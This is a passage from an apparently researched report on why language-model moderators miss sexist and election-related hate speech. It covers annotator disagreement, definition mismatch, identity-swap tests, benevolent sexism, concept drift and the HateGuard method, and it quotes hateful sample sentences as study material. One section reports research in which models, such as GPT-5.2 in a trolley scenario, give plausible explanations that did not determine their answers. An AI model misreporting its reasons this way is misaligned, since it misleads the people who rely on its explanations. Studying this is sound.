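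GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller models trained on the labels were wrong more often on comments that annotators disagreed about. Their error rates were 30–45% on these contested comments and 9–23% on the unanimous ones. A randomly chosen annotator disagrees with the majority on a contested comment a third of the time, so the models did about as well as a person would on those comments. Samory and colleagues found a similar pattern in English, where their best model was less accurate on messages that divided the crowdworkers.

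Scoring models against majority labels can also make a defensible verdict count as an error. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 19 comments that disparaged women as a group and that at least some of the models had flagged, although most of the annotators had judged them not sexist. For 14 of them, one of the three annotators had voted "sexist". Flagging any of those 14 matched that annotator's vote but still counted as a false positive. Similarly, a model's verdict can count as a miss when it matches the vote of the one annotator who found a comment harmless.

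The election dataset has only one annotator's final labels, but its kappa allows a rough estimate. If two annotators each flag the same share p of tweets, the expected recall of one against the other is

expected recall = p + kappa × (1 − p)

With p at 0.117 and a kappa of 0.62, this gives 66%. For the first batch, which had a kappa of −0.02, it gives about 10%. Both estimates are imprecise because each kappa comes from 100 tweets, of which only about a dozen would have been hateful.

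GPT-3.5-turbo's recall of 24% is far below that expected of a second annotator using the finished guidelines, so ordinary disagreement between people applying the same rules can't explain it. But the model had no guidelines, and its recall is above the estimate for annotators who had not yet settled whether name-calling counted as hate.

### How much a mismatch of definitions could explain

The argument that low recall reflects a mismatch of definitions can be written as a formula. Let q be the share of the posts labelled hateful that also meet the model's own working definition. Then

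measured recall = q × (recall on posts inside the model's definition) + (1 − q) × (share flagged outside it)

Suppose GPT-3.5-turbo flags 95% of the posts that meet its definition of hate, which was its recall on HateXplain, and flags posts that don't meet it at the same low rate as the harmless posts in each dataset. Its recall would then match the measured figures if its definition covered 29% of the posts labeled sexist and 24% of the election tweets labeled hateful. Those shares are plausible given how the labels were made.

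But other combinations fit the overall recall figure equally well. If the model's definition covered 60% of the sexist posts, its recall on those would have to be about 48%, and roughly half of its misses would be real errors.

Grimminger and Klinger found evidence of a large mismatch when they trained BERT, an early language model, on two other collections of hateful and offensive posts and tested it on the election tweets. Depending on the training collection, only 8% or 20% of the tweets it flagged were hateful by the election labels. They concluded that the datasets' concepts of hate are "not fully comparable". Differences in topic and sampling may also have contributed to the low percentages.

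They also trained BERT on the election labels, and it had 54% recall and 52% precision on held-out election tweets. GPT-3.5-turbo had about the same precision but less than half the recall. So training on the dataset's own labels seems to help a lot, as one would expect from the mismatch argument. But BERT still missed almost half of the hateful tweets. Some of those misses may come from inconsistent labels or from having only about 300 hateful examples in training. Others are probably tweets that are hard to recognise as hateful under any definition, because they depend on knowledge that BERT didn't have.

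In the Arabic study, Bazaid and Zubiaga directly tested a mismatch in definitions. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra either the annotators' definition, which covers sexism against women, or a gender-neutral one that never mentions women, and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

| Prompt | Definition | False positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Gender-neutral | 269.7 | 0.875 |
| No examples | Annotators' | 235.3 | 0.885 |
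| With examples | Gender-neutral | 238.0 | 0.897 |
| With examples | Annotators' | 206.3 | 0.888 |

The counts are averages over three runs. Using the annotators' definition instead of the gender-neutral one cut false positives by about 13%, while recall changed by about one percentage point, up in one case and down in the other. Much of the improvement came from criticism of men, which can fall under the gender-neutral definition but not the annotators'. Among the false positives that only GPT-5.6 Terra made, 22 of 115 were criticism of men with the gender-neutral definition, compared with one of 89 with the annotators'. False positives fell by about a quarter on comments in Moroccan dialect and not at all on those in Saudi dialect.

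This result supports only part of the mismatch argument. A definition that was too broad caused false alarms, and correcting it removed some of them. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether a definition that is too narrow causes misses, because neither version was narrower than the annotators' definition and recall was already high with both. GPT-3.5-turbo was closer to this untested case, since its prompt asked about hate speech while the labels recorded sexism or political insults.

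### Misses that would remain under any reasonable definition

Some posts count as hate speech under almost any definition. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* describes a 2023 proposal to classify a text as hate speech if it meets at least one legally enforceable definition. That rule would identify candidate posts, but it is too broad for identifying errors, since a model could reasonably follow a different definition. A stricter test is whether a post meets all the definitions. All ten that Girón and colleagues compared involve a protected target and hostile content, so missing a post that clearly has both is an error under any of them.

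In the sexism data, this would include slurs against women, calls to harm them, and statements that they are subhuman. It would exclude most attacks on feminism and many stereotypes. In the election data, it would include attacks on a candidate's sex, race or religion. Grimminger and Klinger reproduce a tweet that insults Kamala Harris with a gendered slur and an apparent reference to her skin colour. Missing a tweet like that would be hard to defend as a difference of definition, even though it targets a politician.

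The Arabic study gives an estimate of the errors that remain when the definition matches. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3–11% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, depending on the test set, and the smaller trained models missed 12–26%. Neither a mismatched definition nor a split vote explains those misses. Missing context might explain a few. All four systems that Bazaid and Zubiaga compared missed the same 14 sexist comments, and six of those were sexist only in light of the video or surrounding thread, which the models never saw.

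### How a study could separate the two

A study could have several people relabel both the posts that a model missed and the posts that it caught, using a written platform policy and without knowing the model's answers. Both groups are necessary because recall can't be calculated from the misses alone. The study should keep every vote. Recall on the posts that everyone labelled hateful would then measure errors, and the remaining misses would be disagreements or borderline cases.

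As a second step, researchers could ask the model about each part of the definition for every missed post: who the target is, whether the post demeans them, and on what basis. If the model correctly identifies "DonTheCon" as an insult to a candidate but still classifies it as not hate speech, the miss is a disagreement about the definition. If it does not identify the insult, the miss is an error of understanding. The model's answers to separate questions may not reflect how it reached its original verdict, so researchers would need to check them against the relabelled posts.

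Edited pairs of posts could provide that check. Samory and colleagues asked crowdworkers to make sexist tweets non-sexist with as few changes as possible, for example by turning "women are usually not as smart as men" into "women are usually as smart as men". Researchers could compare a model's scores for both versions. If the sexist version scores clearly higher but stays below the threshold, the model detects the sexism but applies a higher threshold than the annotators did. If the two scores are the same, the model probably doesn't detect it.

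People would have to check the edits. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, had three language models make such changes automatically and found that the edits often failed to remove the sexism or hate. Given "I do not like female engineering teachers", one system only replaced "engineering" with "managers", so a moderator would be right to give both versions the same score. The original sentence also shows why the relabelling has to come first. The dataset counts it as sexist, but Meta's policy no longer bans saying "I don't like" a protected group, as it once did.

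## Why do models miss sexist posts?

Some models treat hostility towards women as a personal matter, even when they would call the same words hate speech if they were about another group. A controlled experiment shows this clearly, but only for a small share of blunt, hateful sentences. Models miss sexist posts much more often when the wording isn't hostile, for example when a post stereotypes women or praises them in a way that limits them. Overlap between kinds of sexism mostly leads models to pick the wrong label for a post, but they usually still flag it.

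### The same sentence about different groups

Like Fasching and Lelkes, Wang and Song ruled out differences in wording by comparing sentences that differ only in the group they name. They took 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, from the test suite in Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues' *HateCheck* (2020). They used the versions for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. One hateful template is "I have so much disdain for these" followed by the name of the group.

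They ran the sentences through four models from Chinese developers. The prompt asked each model to look for hate speech and give a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, but it didn't define hate speech.

To measure the effect of the group, let e be 1 if the model misses a hateful sentence and 0 if it flags it. The excess false-negative rate for women is then

the average, over all hateful templates, of (e for women − average e for the other six groups)

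Suppose there were only four hateful templates:

| Template | Does the model miss it for women? | Other groups missed, out of six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B | Yes | 3 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| C | No | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| D | No | 3 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

The four differences average 0.25, so the excess is 25 percentage points. A template that the model misses for every group adds nothing to the excess, so difficult wording alone can't produce one.

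In the results below, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences that the model flags and the share of harmless sentences that it clears. The last column counts templates that the model missed for women but caught for other groups.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women, in percentage points (95% interval) | Templates missed for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 30 |
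| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 2 |

Every model has a balanced accuracy above 0.95, but three of them miss hate about women more often than the same hate about other groups. MiniMax M3.1 Flash has the smallest gap between these two miss rates but also the lowest balanced accuracy, so an operator who chose by balanced accuracy alone would not choose the model with the least difference between groups.

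The 30 templates that Hy4 Preview missed make up about 9% of the hateful sentences about women but only 1.3% of all 2,275 hateful sentences in the matched set, so they barely lower its overall score. Hy4 Preview was the worst of the four models, but it still caught about nine in ten of the hateful sentences about women.

Of the 32 sentences about women that Wang and Song list as Hy4 Preview's misses, nine are spelling variants, and the model tended to miss a sentence and its variants together. The intervals treat templates as independent, so they are probably a little too narrow.

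Sending uncertain verdicts to human reviewers wouldn't close the gap, because the models' average confidence in their wrong answers didn't differ systematically between groups. MiniMax M3.1 Flash also gave 84% of its wrong answers a confidence of at least 0.9.

Even before these models, classifiers based on BERT made errors about twice as often on HateCheck's sentences about women as on those about other groups, according to Wang and Song. In 2023 tests for *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, GPT-3.5 caught 98% of HateCheck's hateful sentences, but sentences about women made up 47.6% of its misses. An even spread across the seven groups, which are similar in size, would put women's share at about 14%. (The published table presents the groups' percentages as error rates, but they add up to about 100, and 47.6% matches 30 of 63 misses.)

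### Group hatred or personal dislike

Wang and Song looked for a cause in the reasons the models gave. Hy4 Preview cleared "I really can't stand women like you" as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". When the sentence said "trans people" instead, the model called it hate speech against a group. GLM-5.3-Flash cleared a threat to murder "that woman" as exaggerated frustration with an individual but flagged the same threat against "that trans person".

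Wang and Song counted such cases by searching the models' reasons for set phrases. They counted a template as a contrast if the model cleared the sentence about women as personal or not aimed at a group, but cited protected status when flagging another version. They found this contrast in 22 of Hy4 Preview's 30 missed templates, 9 of DeepSeek Flash's 16 and 4 of GLM-5.3-Flash's 6. When these models flagged the other versions, they described the sentence as personal in at most 7% of their reasons. The search included the phrase "toward a woman" but no equivalent for some other groups, such as "toward a Muslim", so the count may slightly overstate the contrast.

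Researchers infer that the models use a narrower definition of hate speech when the target is women. The models appear to flag dislike of other groups on its own, but flag dislike of women only when the post also contains a slur, dehumanising language or a call for violence.

Ordinary usage may explain part of this shift. "Woman" is the normal word for an adult female, so "that woman" may simply point someone out. A speaker who says "that trans person" mentions a trait they could have left out, which suggests that the trait matters. HateCheck's definition covers abuse of group members for being part of the group, and a speaker who threatens to murder "that woman" hasn't said why they are angry. A model that clears this threat is arguably applying the definition correctly, although HateCheck labels the threat hateful.

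Grammar can't explain every miss, because Hy4 Preview also cleared "Women are just so sickening", which doesn't refer to a particular woman. Wang and Song don't report how many of the missed sentences refer to particular women, a count that would show how much of the gap could come from grammar.

### Why the stated reasons are weak evidence

A model's explanation of its verdict is also generated text, and it may not describe how the model reached the verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt such explanations: a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, asking for an explanation can change the answer, and a model can generate a coherent justification for an answer that came from a bias or a mistake. Wang and Song's prompt also listed the label before the reason, so a model that followed this order gave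 its verdict before generating the reason.

A model's explanation of its answer can help predict how it will answer similar questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to explain their answers to questions about health, business and ethics. Five other models then predicted how each model would answer a slightly different question, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanations eliminated 11–37% of the wrong predictions. But in 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five to predict the wrong answer.

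One of those cases closely resembles the identity swap. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, so the principle sounded reasonable but hadn't determined its choice. But when the task was to predict people's incomes, changing a person's sex didn't make a misleading explanation more likely.

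Wang and Song's own results give a stronger reason to doubt that GLM-5.3-Flash excluded threats against individuals. All four models made the same mistake on 26 HateCheck sentences. In 24 of these, they flagged abuse of individuals or of targets that aren't protected, which HateCheck doesn't count as hate speech. One of the sentences was "She should be killed," which GLM-5.3-Flash would have cleared if it excluded such threats.

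Wang and Song treat the models' reasons as stated criteria and don't claim that they reveal the internal process. The evidence for the gap doesn't depend on those reasons, because the verdicts changed when only the group did. But the idea that the models read posts about women as personal is still a hypothesis about why the verdicts changed. Other possible causes are how often the training text uses "women" in personal complaints and how much weight safety training gives to each group. Wang and Song call for research on training data and safety training but tested neither.

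### Adding a definition that lists sex

If the models missed sexist posts because they overlooked that hate speech rules protect women, a definition that says so should help. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists ten protected characteristics, including sex, to the prompt and reran all 2,947 matched sentences.

| Model | Excess misses for women without the definition | With the definition |
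|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 points | 6.7 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

The definition didn't close the gap. Personal explanations still appeared in 20 of Hy4 Preview's 27 remaining misses and 8 of DeepSeek Flash's 9. DeepSeek Flash used the definition to clear the threat to murder "that woman", saying the threat didn't target her for belonging to a protected group. It flagged the same threat for all six other groups.

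The test doesn't rule out a modest benefit, however. The number of templates DeepSeek Flash missed fell from 16 to 9, and the 95% interval for the change in its gap runs from a 4.1-point reduction, which would close nearly the whole gap, to a 0.5-point increase. Wang and Song also tried only one definition, so another wording might work better.

Adding the definition, which doesn't list immigrants, raised Hy4 Preview's excess misses for hate against them from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model cleared 13 sentences that it had flagged before, and the reason it gave was that immigrants weren't on the list. Its remaining gap for women therefore can't be due to the definition having no effect on its verdicts.

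### Sexism without hostile words

The personal reading can't explain most of the misses in Guo and colleagues' test. GPT-3.5's 30 misses on HateCheck are at most 9% of the suite's hateful sentences about women, but GPT-3.5-turbo missed 69% of the sexist tweets in CallMeSexist. HateCheck's sentences are mostly blunt, while most of the tweets are civil in tone. CallMeSexist's broader labels account for part of the difference, and the tweets' lack of hostile wording probably does too.

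The psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske distinguish two forms of sexism. Hostile sexism degrades women or seeks to control them. Benevolent sexism idealises women and uses that ideal to restrict them. As *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains, benevolent attitudes feel positive to the person who holds them, although they imply that women are weak and less competent. Each form covers the same three areas:

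| Area | Hostile form | Benevolent form |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Women need men to control them | Men should protect women and provide for them |
| Differences between the sexes | Men are more competent in public life | Women are purer and more caring |
| Sexuality | Women use sex to manipulate men | A man is incomplete without a woman |

*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for both forms of sexism in House of Commons speeches. A keyword search had found 6,531 speeches from 1809 to 2004 that seemed to concern women's voting rights. To check the model, two annotators read 300 of these speeches, chosen at random. Each spent about 40 hours on the task, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

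The annotators found sexism in 66 speeches, and Claude flagged 39. Its precision was 0.77–0.86, so most of its flags were correct, but its recall was only 0.43–0.46. In a 1933 speech that it missed, Sir H. Croft said that Viscountess Astor "would be content, I believe, with one vote for every woman." The annotators read this as a sarcastic suggestion that she would really want more than one, but Claude read it as support for her and found no sexism.

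The published counts and agreement figures imply that Claude caught hostile and benevolent speeches at about the same rate, with 12 of the 28 hostile speeches (43%) and between 23 and 25 of the 54 benevolent ones (43–46%). A speech can be hostile in Glick and Fiske's sense without containing an insult that a moderator would recognise. In 1905, for example, Mr. Labouchere told the Commons that women were "nervous, emotional, and had very little sense of proportion", which denies women's competence but uses the language of ordinary debate.

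Some evidence suggests that models have more trouble with benevolent sexism than with hostile sexism. The researchers also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on the 300 speeches, and all four models agreed more closely with the annotators about hostile sexism. DeepSeek V3 had the largest difference, with a kappa of 0.64 for hostile sexism and 0.25 for benevolent. But kappa reflects both misses and false alarms, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from misses. People may have similar trouble, since *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) cites research in which hostile sexism was easier to identify, especially for men.

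The procedure may also have lowered Claude's recall in two ways. Claude first decided whether each speech was relevant to women's political rights, and it looked for sexism only in those it judged relevant. The reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly discarded about 25 of the 139 relevant speeches, so it missed any sexism in them. Claude also had to support each flag with an exact quotation and name one of the subtypes in the table, which could have led it to miss speeches whose sexism lay in their overall argument.

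The labels are also uncertain. Before the annotators discussed their labels, their agreement about sexism had a kappa of only 0.27–0.34. If each had flagged the same share of speeches as were finally labeled sexist, the earlier formula for expected recall would give 37–48% for one annotator measured against the other. Claude's recall falls within that range, but the comparison is rough because Claude was measured against the labels settled after discussion. Claude's high precision suggests that it flagged mainly the clearer cases.

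### Jokes and put-downs on GitHub

*Beyond Binary Moderation* (Dev, Sultana and Bosu, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,440 comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. GitHub comments are much shorter than speeches and use modern language. The set had 1,000 neutral comments and 40 from each of 11 categories of abuse, such as stereotyping, threats, sexual harassment and anti-LGBTQ+ language.

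The researchers revised the prompt through 20 versions, and the final one contained definitions, 33 examples and rules for sarcasm. With it, GPT-4o still missed 103 of the 440 abusive comments, a recall of 76.6%. It wrongly flagged only 6 neutral comments, a precision of 98.25%. The researchers had improved the prompt by studying errors on the same dataset, so recall on new comments would probably be lower.

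Three categories accounted for 59 of the 103 misses:

| Category | Comments missed, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Remarks on physical appearance | 22 |
| Discrediting someone's skill or intelligence | 21 |
| Sexual objectification | 16 |

By contrast, GPT-4o correctly labelled 37 of the 40 anti-LGBTQ+ comments. Many of the comments it missed were jokes or allusions. It did not flag a reference to "Mean Girls" as harmful, though the annotators had labelled it as a put-down. It described a "yo mama so fat" joke as concern about health.

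GPT-4o also cleared a comment containing a crude gendered insult, so subtlety doesn't explain all of these misses. Its stated reason for such misses was that the remarks weren't directed at a specific individual. Hy4 Preview often gave the opposite reason, that a sentence was about an individual. Some of the other misses may be disagreements with the labels, which, for example, count a pun on "bra" as abuse when a moderator could reasonably allow it.

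Language models can recognise sexism expressed without hostile words, at least when the prompt asks about it directly. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, 1,120 Italian Facebook comments that express misogyny only implicitly. From the text alone, the model caught 77% of them with an English prompt and 84% with an Italian one. It caught 97% of 2,344 English messages that were also classed as implicit but contained more slurs. Neither set included harmless posts, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the results don't measure false alarms.

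Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic study is a better test because it included harmless comments. GPT-5.6 Terra caught 73 sexist comments that both smaller models trained on sexism labels missed. Bazaid and Zubiaga classified 20 of these as benevolent statements or rules about how women or men should behave, and another 21 as sexist generalisations inside longer comments. GPT-5.6 Terra also flagged too many harmless comments, so it may have caught some of the 73 because it has a lower threshold for calling something sexist.

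### Categories that overlap

Confusing one category with another usually doesn't cause a miss, because the moderator still flags the post unless it allows the second category. In the GitHub results, GPT-4o labelled 15 of the sexual harassment comments as anti-LGBTQ+ abuse, often because they contained a word such as "gay". The label was wrong, but a moderator that only had to decide whether to flag each comment would still have flagged these.

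An unclear category can lead a model to choose "neutral". With the first prompt, GPT-4o's F1 for "victim blaming" was zero. Dev and colleagues renamed the category "dismissing", described the behaviour in more detail and added examples, and the F1 rose to at least 0.75. They made these changes together, so the new name may not account for all of the improvement.

Human labels are less reliable when categories of sexism overlap. *Explaining Matters* (Khan, Jhumka and Pergola, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement between annotators in a large sexism dataset to fine-grained categories with ambiguous boundaries. In political debate, a model may also mistake criticism of sexism for sexism.

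*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026) separates misogyny, which is hostile to women, from stereotyping, which generalises about them without open hostility. The dataset contains 867 Facebook comments about a controversy involving one female celebrity. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 labelled the comments independently, and an expert settled their disagreements. Both models matched the final labels better when Gajewska merged the two categories, so some of their errors came from confusing misogyny with stereotyping.

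Smaller models were much worse at identifying stereotyping than misogyny. A Polish version of BERT, trained on these labels, had an F1 of 0.73 for misogyny and 0.20 for stereotyping. Bielik, a Polish LLM prompted with definitions, scored 0.42 and 0.10. A classifier that had already been trained on a broad range of unsafe content did better on stereotyping, reaching 0.67 after further training on the Polish comments. The stereotyping scores are all imprecise, because the dataset has only 44 stereotyping comments and the test set has about nine.

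Telling misogyny apart from stereotypes matters most on platforms that remove misogyny but permit some stereotypes, as Meta does. If a model mistakes a misogynistic comment for a permitted stereotype, the comment stays up.

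## Why do models miss hate tied to an election or another event?

A model may miss hate tied to an event because it hasn't learned a word's new meaning, or because it interprets the post correctly but doesn't classify it as hate speech. Researchers have paid more attention to the first cause, but it probably explains fewer of the misses than they suggest. In HateGuard, a 2023 study of hate surrounding three major events, GPT-4 caught most of the hateful tweets with a generic prompt.

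### Four causes

The posts in this table are invented, and so are the events behind them.

| Cause | Invented post | Why a model might clear it |
|---|---|---|
| A term coined after the model's training data ends | "No more ferrylings in our town." (The word is a campaign nickname for immigrants who arrived by ferry.) | The model has never seen the word |
| A familiar word that the event has made hostile | "Far too many umbrellas on the bus today." (A candidate mocked a shelter for giving refugees umbrellas, and the word stuck to them.) | The literal reading makes sense |
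| A target outside the usual protected groups | "Plum Party voters are too dim to be trusted with a ballot." | Party supporters aren't on the model's list of groups |
| Hostility read as ordinary political opinion | "People of that faith have no business on the town council." | It resembles a view about who should hold office |

A model splits a new term such as "ferrylings" into familiar pieces, and the rest of the sentence can indicate that someone is unwelcome. But neither shows that the term refers to immigrants, so the model may classify the post as a complaint about tourists.

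Familiar words are harder, because nothing in the post shows that they need looking up. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) describes how everyday words such as "snowflake" gain a hostile sense and keep the harmless one, so a moderator can't flag the word wherever it appears. Whole phrases can change in the same way. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* (Christopher, *Los Angeles Times*) described a Facebook image of a sniper on a roof with the caption "Vote from the rooftops". In right-wing subcultures, the slogan means taking up arms if voting fails. Without the image, a model could easily read it as encouragement to vote.

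When a post attacks a party's voters, a model that clears it has missed hate speech only if the operator's definition covers those voters. Insults to political opponents count as hate speech in the 2020 election dataset's labels, but mostly not under Meta's policy. A model can also apply a list of protected groups very literally, as Hy4 Preview did when the definition in its prompt left out immigrants.

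The post about the town council contains all the information needed to classify it, so the model only has to determine whether excluding people by religion is hate speech or politics. Models can recognise political hostility when prompted to look for it. *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (2025) covers 18 million tweets from 19 countries and used prompts to identify attacks on political opponents, including mere criticism. Both models tested did extremely well on 1,186 tweets from the 2018 US elections that people had already labelled. But this result doesn't show how often a model classifies hostility as opinion when prompted to look for hate speech. Of the four causes, this one has the least direct evidence.

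### Concept drift

Machine-learning researchers call it concept drift when the things a system has to detect change over time. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) gives the example of face recognition during the pandemic, when the software suddenly had to cope with masks. It defines drift as

P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, y) for some X

Here X is a post, y is its correct label, and P_t is the probability of finding that combination at time t. The probability can be split into two factors:

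P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y given X)

The first factor, P(X), is how often people write a particular post, which changes when a campaign introduces new words such as "ferrylings". The second is how likely that post is to be hateful, which changes when a word such as "umbrellas" acquires a hostile meaning. A model does not learn about either change if it happens after training ends. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) raises the same objection to moderation by prompt and describes an LLM's decisions as based on "a warped mirror of past language" rather than current use.

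The definition also covers a change in the base rate, even if words keep their meanings. This matters when interpreting the most direct measurement of drift in hate speech detection, which comes from *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 20 language models on 3,000 English Reddit posts from a dataset of online attacks in Singapore. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for posts written in 2017 to 0.60 for those from 2022. The researchers argue that models rely on older meanings and fail to recognise newer ones, as with "gammon", a word for ham that became a British political insult.

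But F1 on hateful posts also falls when those posts become rarer, and in this dataset they did. One of the small models, FLAN-T5-small, appears to have called every post harmless. The F1 of such a model on harmless posts depends only on how many of the posts are harmless, so its scores show roughly how the mix changed. Combined with GPT-4o's published F1 scores, that mix gives an estimate of GPT-4o's recall and false-positive rate:

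| | 2017 posts | 2022 posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o's F1 on harmless posts | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Share of posts that are hateful (estimated) | about 50% | about 29% |
| GPT-4o's recall (estimated) | about 0.81 | about 0.81 |
| GPT-4o's false-positive rate (estimated) | about 31% | about 36% |

By this estimate, GPT-4o missed about one hateful post in five in both years. Its F1 fell mostly because a smaller share of the posts was hateful, and partly because it raised more false alarms. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5-turbo's recall rose from about 0.87 for 2017 to 0.93 for 2022. Recall did fall for some smaller models, such as FLAN-T5-large, which dropped from about 0.79 to 0.70. The estimates are rough, but they show no sign that either GPT model missed more hate as the language changed.

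GPT-4o's training data also ran to October 2023, later than any of these posts, so the test can't show how the model handles language that wasn't in that data.

A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested new terms more directly, using 341 pairs of sentences that differ in one word. One version has an established word and the other has a term from 2020–2023. The meaning stays the same, so the verdict should too. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the pairs and GPT-3.5-turbo on 14.9%. Newly blended words, like "doomscrolling", caused the most changes on average. These figures include changes in both directions, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a miss. Many new terms from this period, such as "long covid", also aren't insults.

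Operators can't rely on standard hate speech benchmarks to find a model that copes well with change. The researchers compared the models' rankings on four of these benchmarks with their rankings in the two experiments. Six of the eight correlations were below −0.1, but every 90% interval included zero, so the data don't show that models with better benchmark scores handle change any better or worse.

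### How HateGuard works

HateGuard was an early attempt to keep a moderator up to date without retraining it. Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023) collected tweets about COVID-19, the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They called the hate that followed each event a "new wave". Of the 4,000 tweets they labelled, 1,647 were hateful, including 314 about the Capitol attack.

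Existing moderation tools had a recall of between 0.15 and 0.31 on these tweets, so at best they missed about seven in ten of the hateful ones. Retraining such tools takes labelled examples, which are scarce when a wave of hate begins.

HateGuard changes the prompt instead:

1. It searches samples from the new wave for derogatory terms and for the groups that people are attacking.
2. It inserts those terms and targets into a prompt template.
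3. In a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, the LLM works through a set series of questions about the tweet.
4. As the event develops and new terms appear, HateGuard updates the lists in the prompt.

For the invented post about ferrylings, the updated prompt would list "ferrylings" as a derogatory term and immigrants as a target. The model could then connect the term to immigrants, even if its training data ended before the campaign began.

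HateGuard did much better than the existing tools, but most of the improvement in recall came from GPT-4 itself rather than the updated lists. With a generic prompt, GPT-4's recall was already between 0.80 and 0.96, so it could recognise most of this hate without help. The added terms, targets and questions mostly improved precision, which means GPT-4 flagged fewer harmless tweets.

That result conflicts with GPT-3.5-turbo's 24% recall on tweets about the 2020 election, where the instruction was also generic. GPT-4 is a stronger model, but researchers also found and labelled the two sets of tweets in different ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the model.

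### How far the HateGuard result carries

Two of the three waves began before GPT-4's training data ended. The data ran to at least September 2021, well into the pandemic and eight months after the Capitol attack. Only the invasion of Ukraine could have come later. The high recall on a generic prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do in the first weeks of an event missing from its training data.

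The sampling also makes the task easier, because the researchers found tweets through hashtags, and a hostile hashtag is a strong clue that a tweet is hateful. A coded post such as "far too many umbrellas on the bus" wouldn't turn up in such a search if it had no hashtag. The test therefore contains little of the coded hate that a moderator is most likely to miss, and recall on a full feed could be much lower.

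For the Capitol attack, every hashtag was aimed at Donald Trump or his supporters, and the labelling rules counted political identity as a possible target. These tweets therefore mainly test whether a moderator flags hostility towards one political camp. Under a policy like Meta's, much of that hostility isn't hate speech. Adding Trump supporters to the list of targets in a prompt changes the policy the model applies. It doesn't supply missing knowledge, since GPT-4 knew who they were. The Capitol set also can't show whether HateGuard would treat hostility towards the other side in the same way.

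The set is also small. If a moderator caught 90% of 314 hateful tweets, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%. The researchers also broke results down by quarter, and for a quarter with 80 hateful tweets, the same catch rate would have an interval from about 81% to 95%. Small changes between quarters in the Capitol wave may therefore be noise.

HateGuard's published precision would not hold on a real platform, because 41% of the labelled tweets were hateful. On such a set, a moderator that catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 93%. If only 1% of posts were hateful, its precision would be 15%, though reducing false alarms would still be valuable.

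Finally, HateGuard can add a term only after people start using it and the system finds it in a sample. This delay matters more for an election than for a pandemic, because a hostile nickname may appear two weeks before the vote and be forgotten a month later. Carefully checked word lists take even longer. Franzese and colleagues narrowed 21,263 candidate terms to 19. To qualify, a word needed a derogatory sense in Wiktionary and at least four uses in a collection of American newspapers from 1770 to 1964. Those requirements suit research on how meanings change over decades, but they would exclude a new nickname.

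### Hate during recent elections

The closest thing to a newer test of election hate is *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 97,696 posts from X (formerly Twitter) that contained both "election" and "2024", and had six LLMs check them for hate speech and four other kinds of content. Crowdworkers labelled a random sample of 1,000 posts, with three votes on each. The researchers grouped the models in threes and took each group's majority vote. The groups' average recall was 0.64 for hate speech, compared with 0.85 for unverified speculation and 0.81 for conspiracy theories.

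So the models missed about a third of the posts that most of the crowdworkers called hate speech. The roughly two-thirds they caught is far better than GPT-3.5-turbo's 24%, but their prompt named the election and defined hate speech to include false statements that damage a person's reputation. A lie about a candidate could therefore count as hate speech.

The human labels were also unreliable. Pairs of crowdworkers had an average kappa of 0.32 on hate speech and a raw agreement of 91%. Together, these figures imply that each crowdworker labelled about 7% of posts as hate, and that they agreed with only about 37% of another crowdworker's hate labels. More conservative crowdworkers labelled slightly more posts as hate speech. The models agreed with each other much more than the crowdworkers did (a kappa of 0.62), so some of the models' misses are probably posts on which the crowdworkers' vote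 could have gone the other way.

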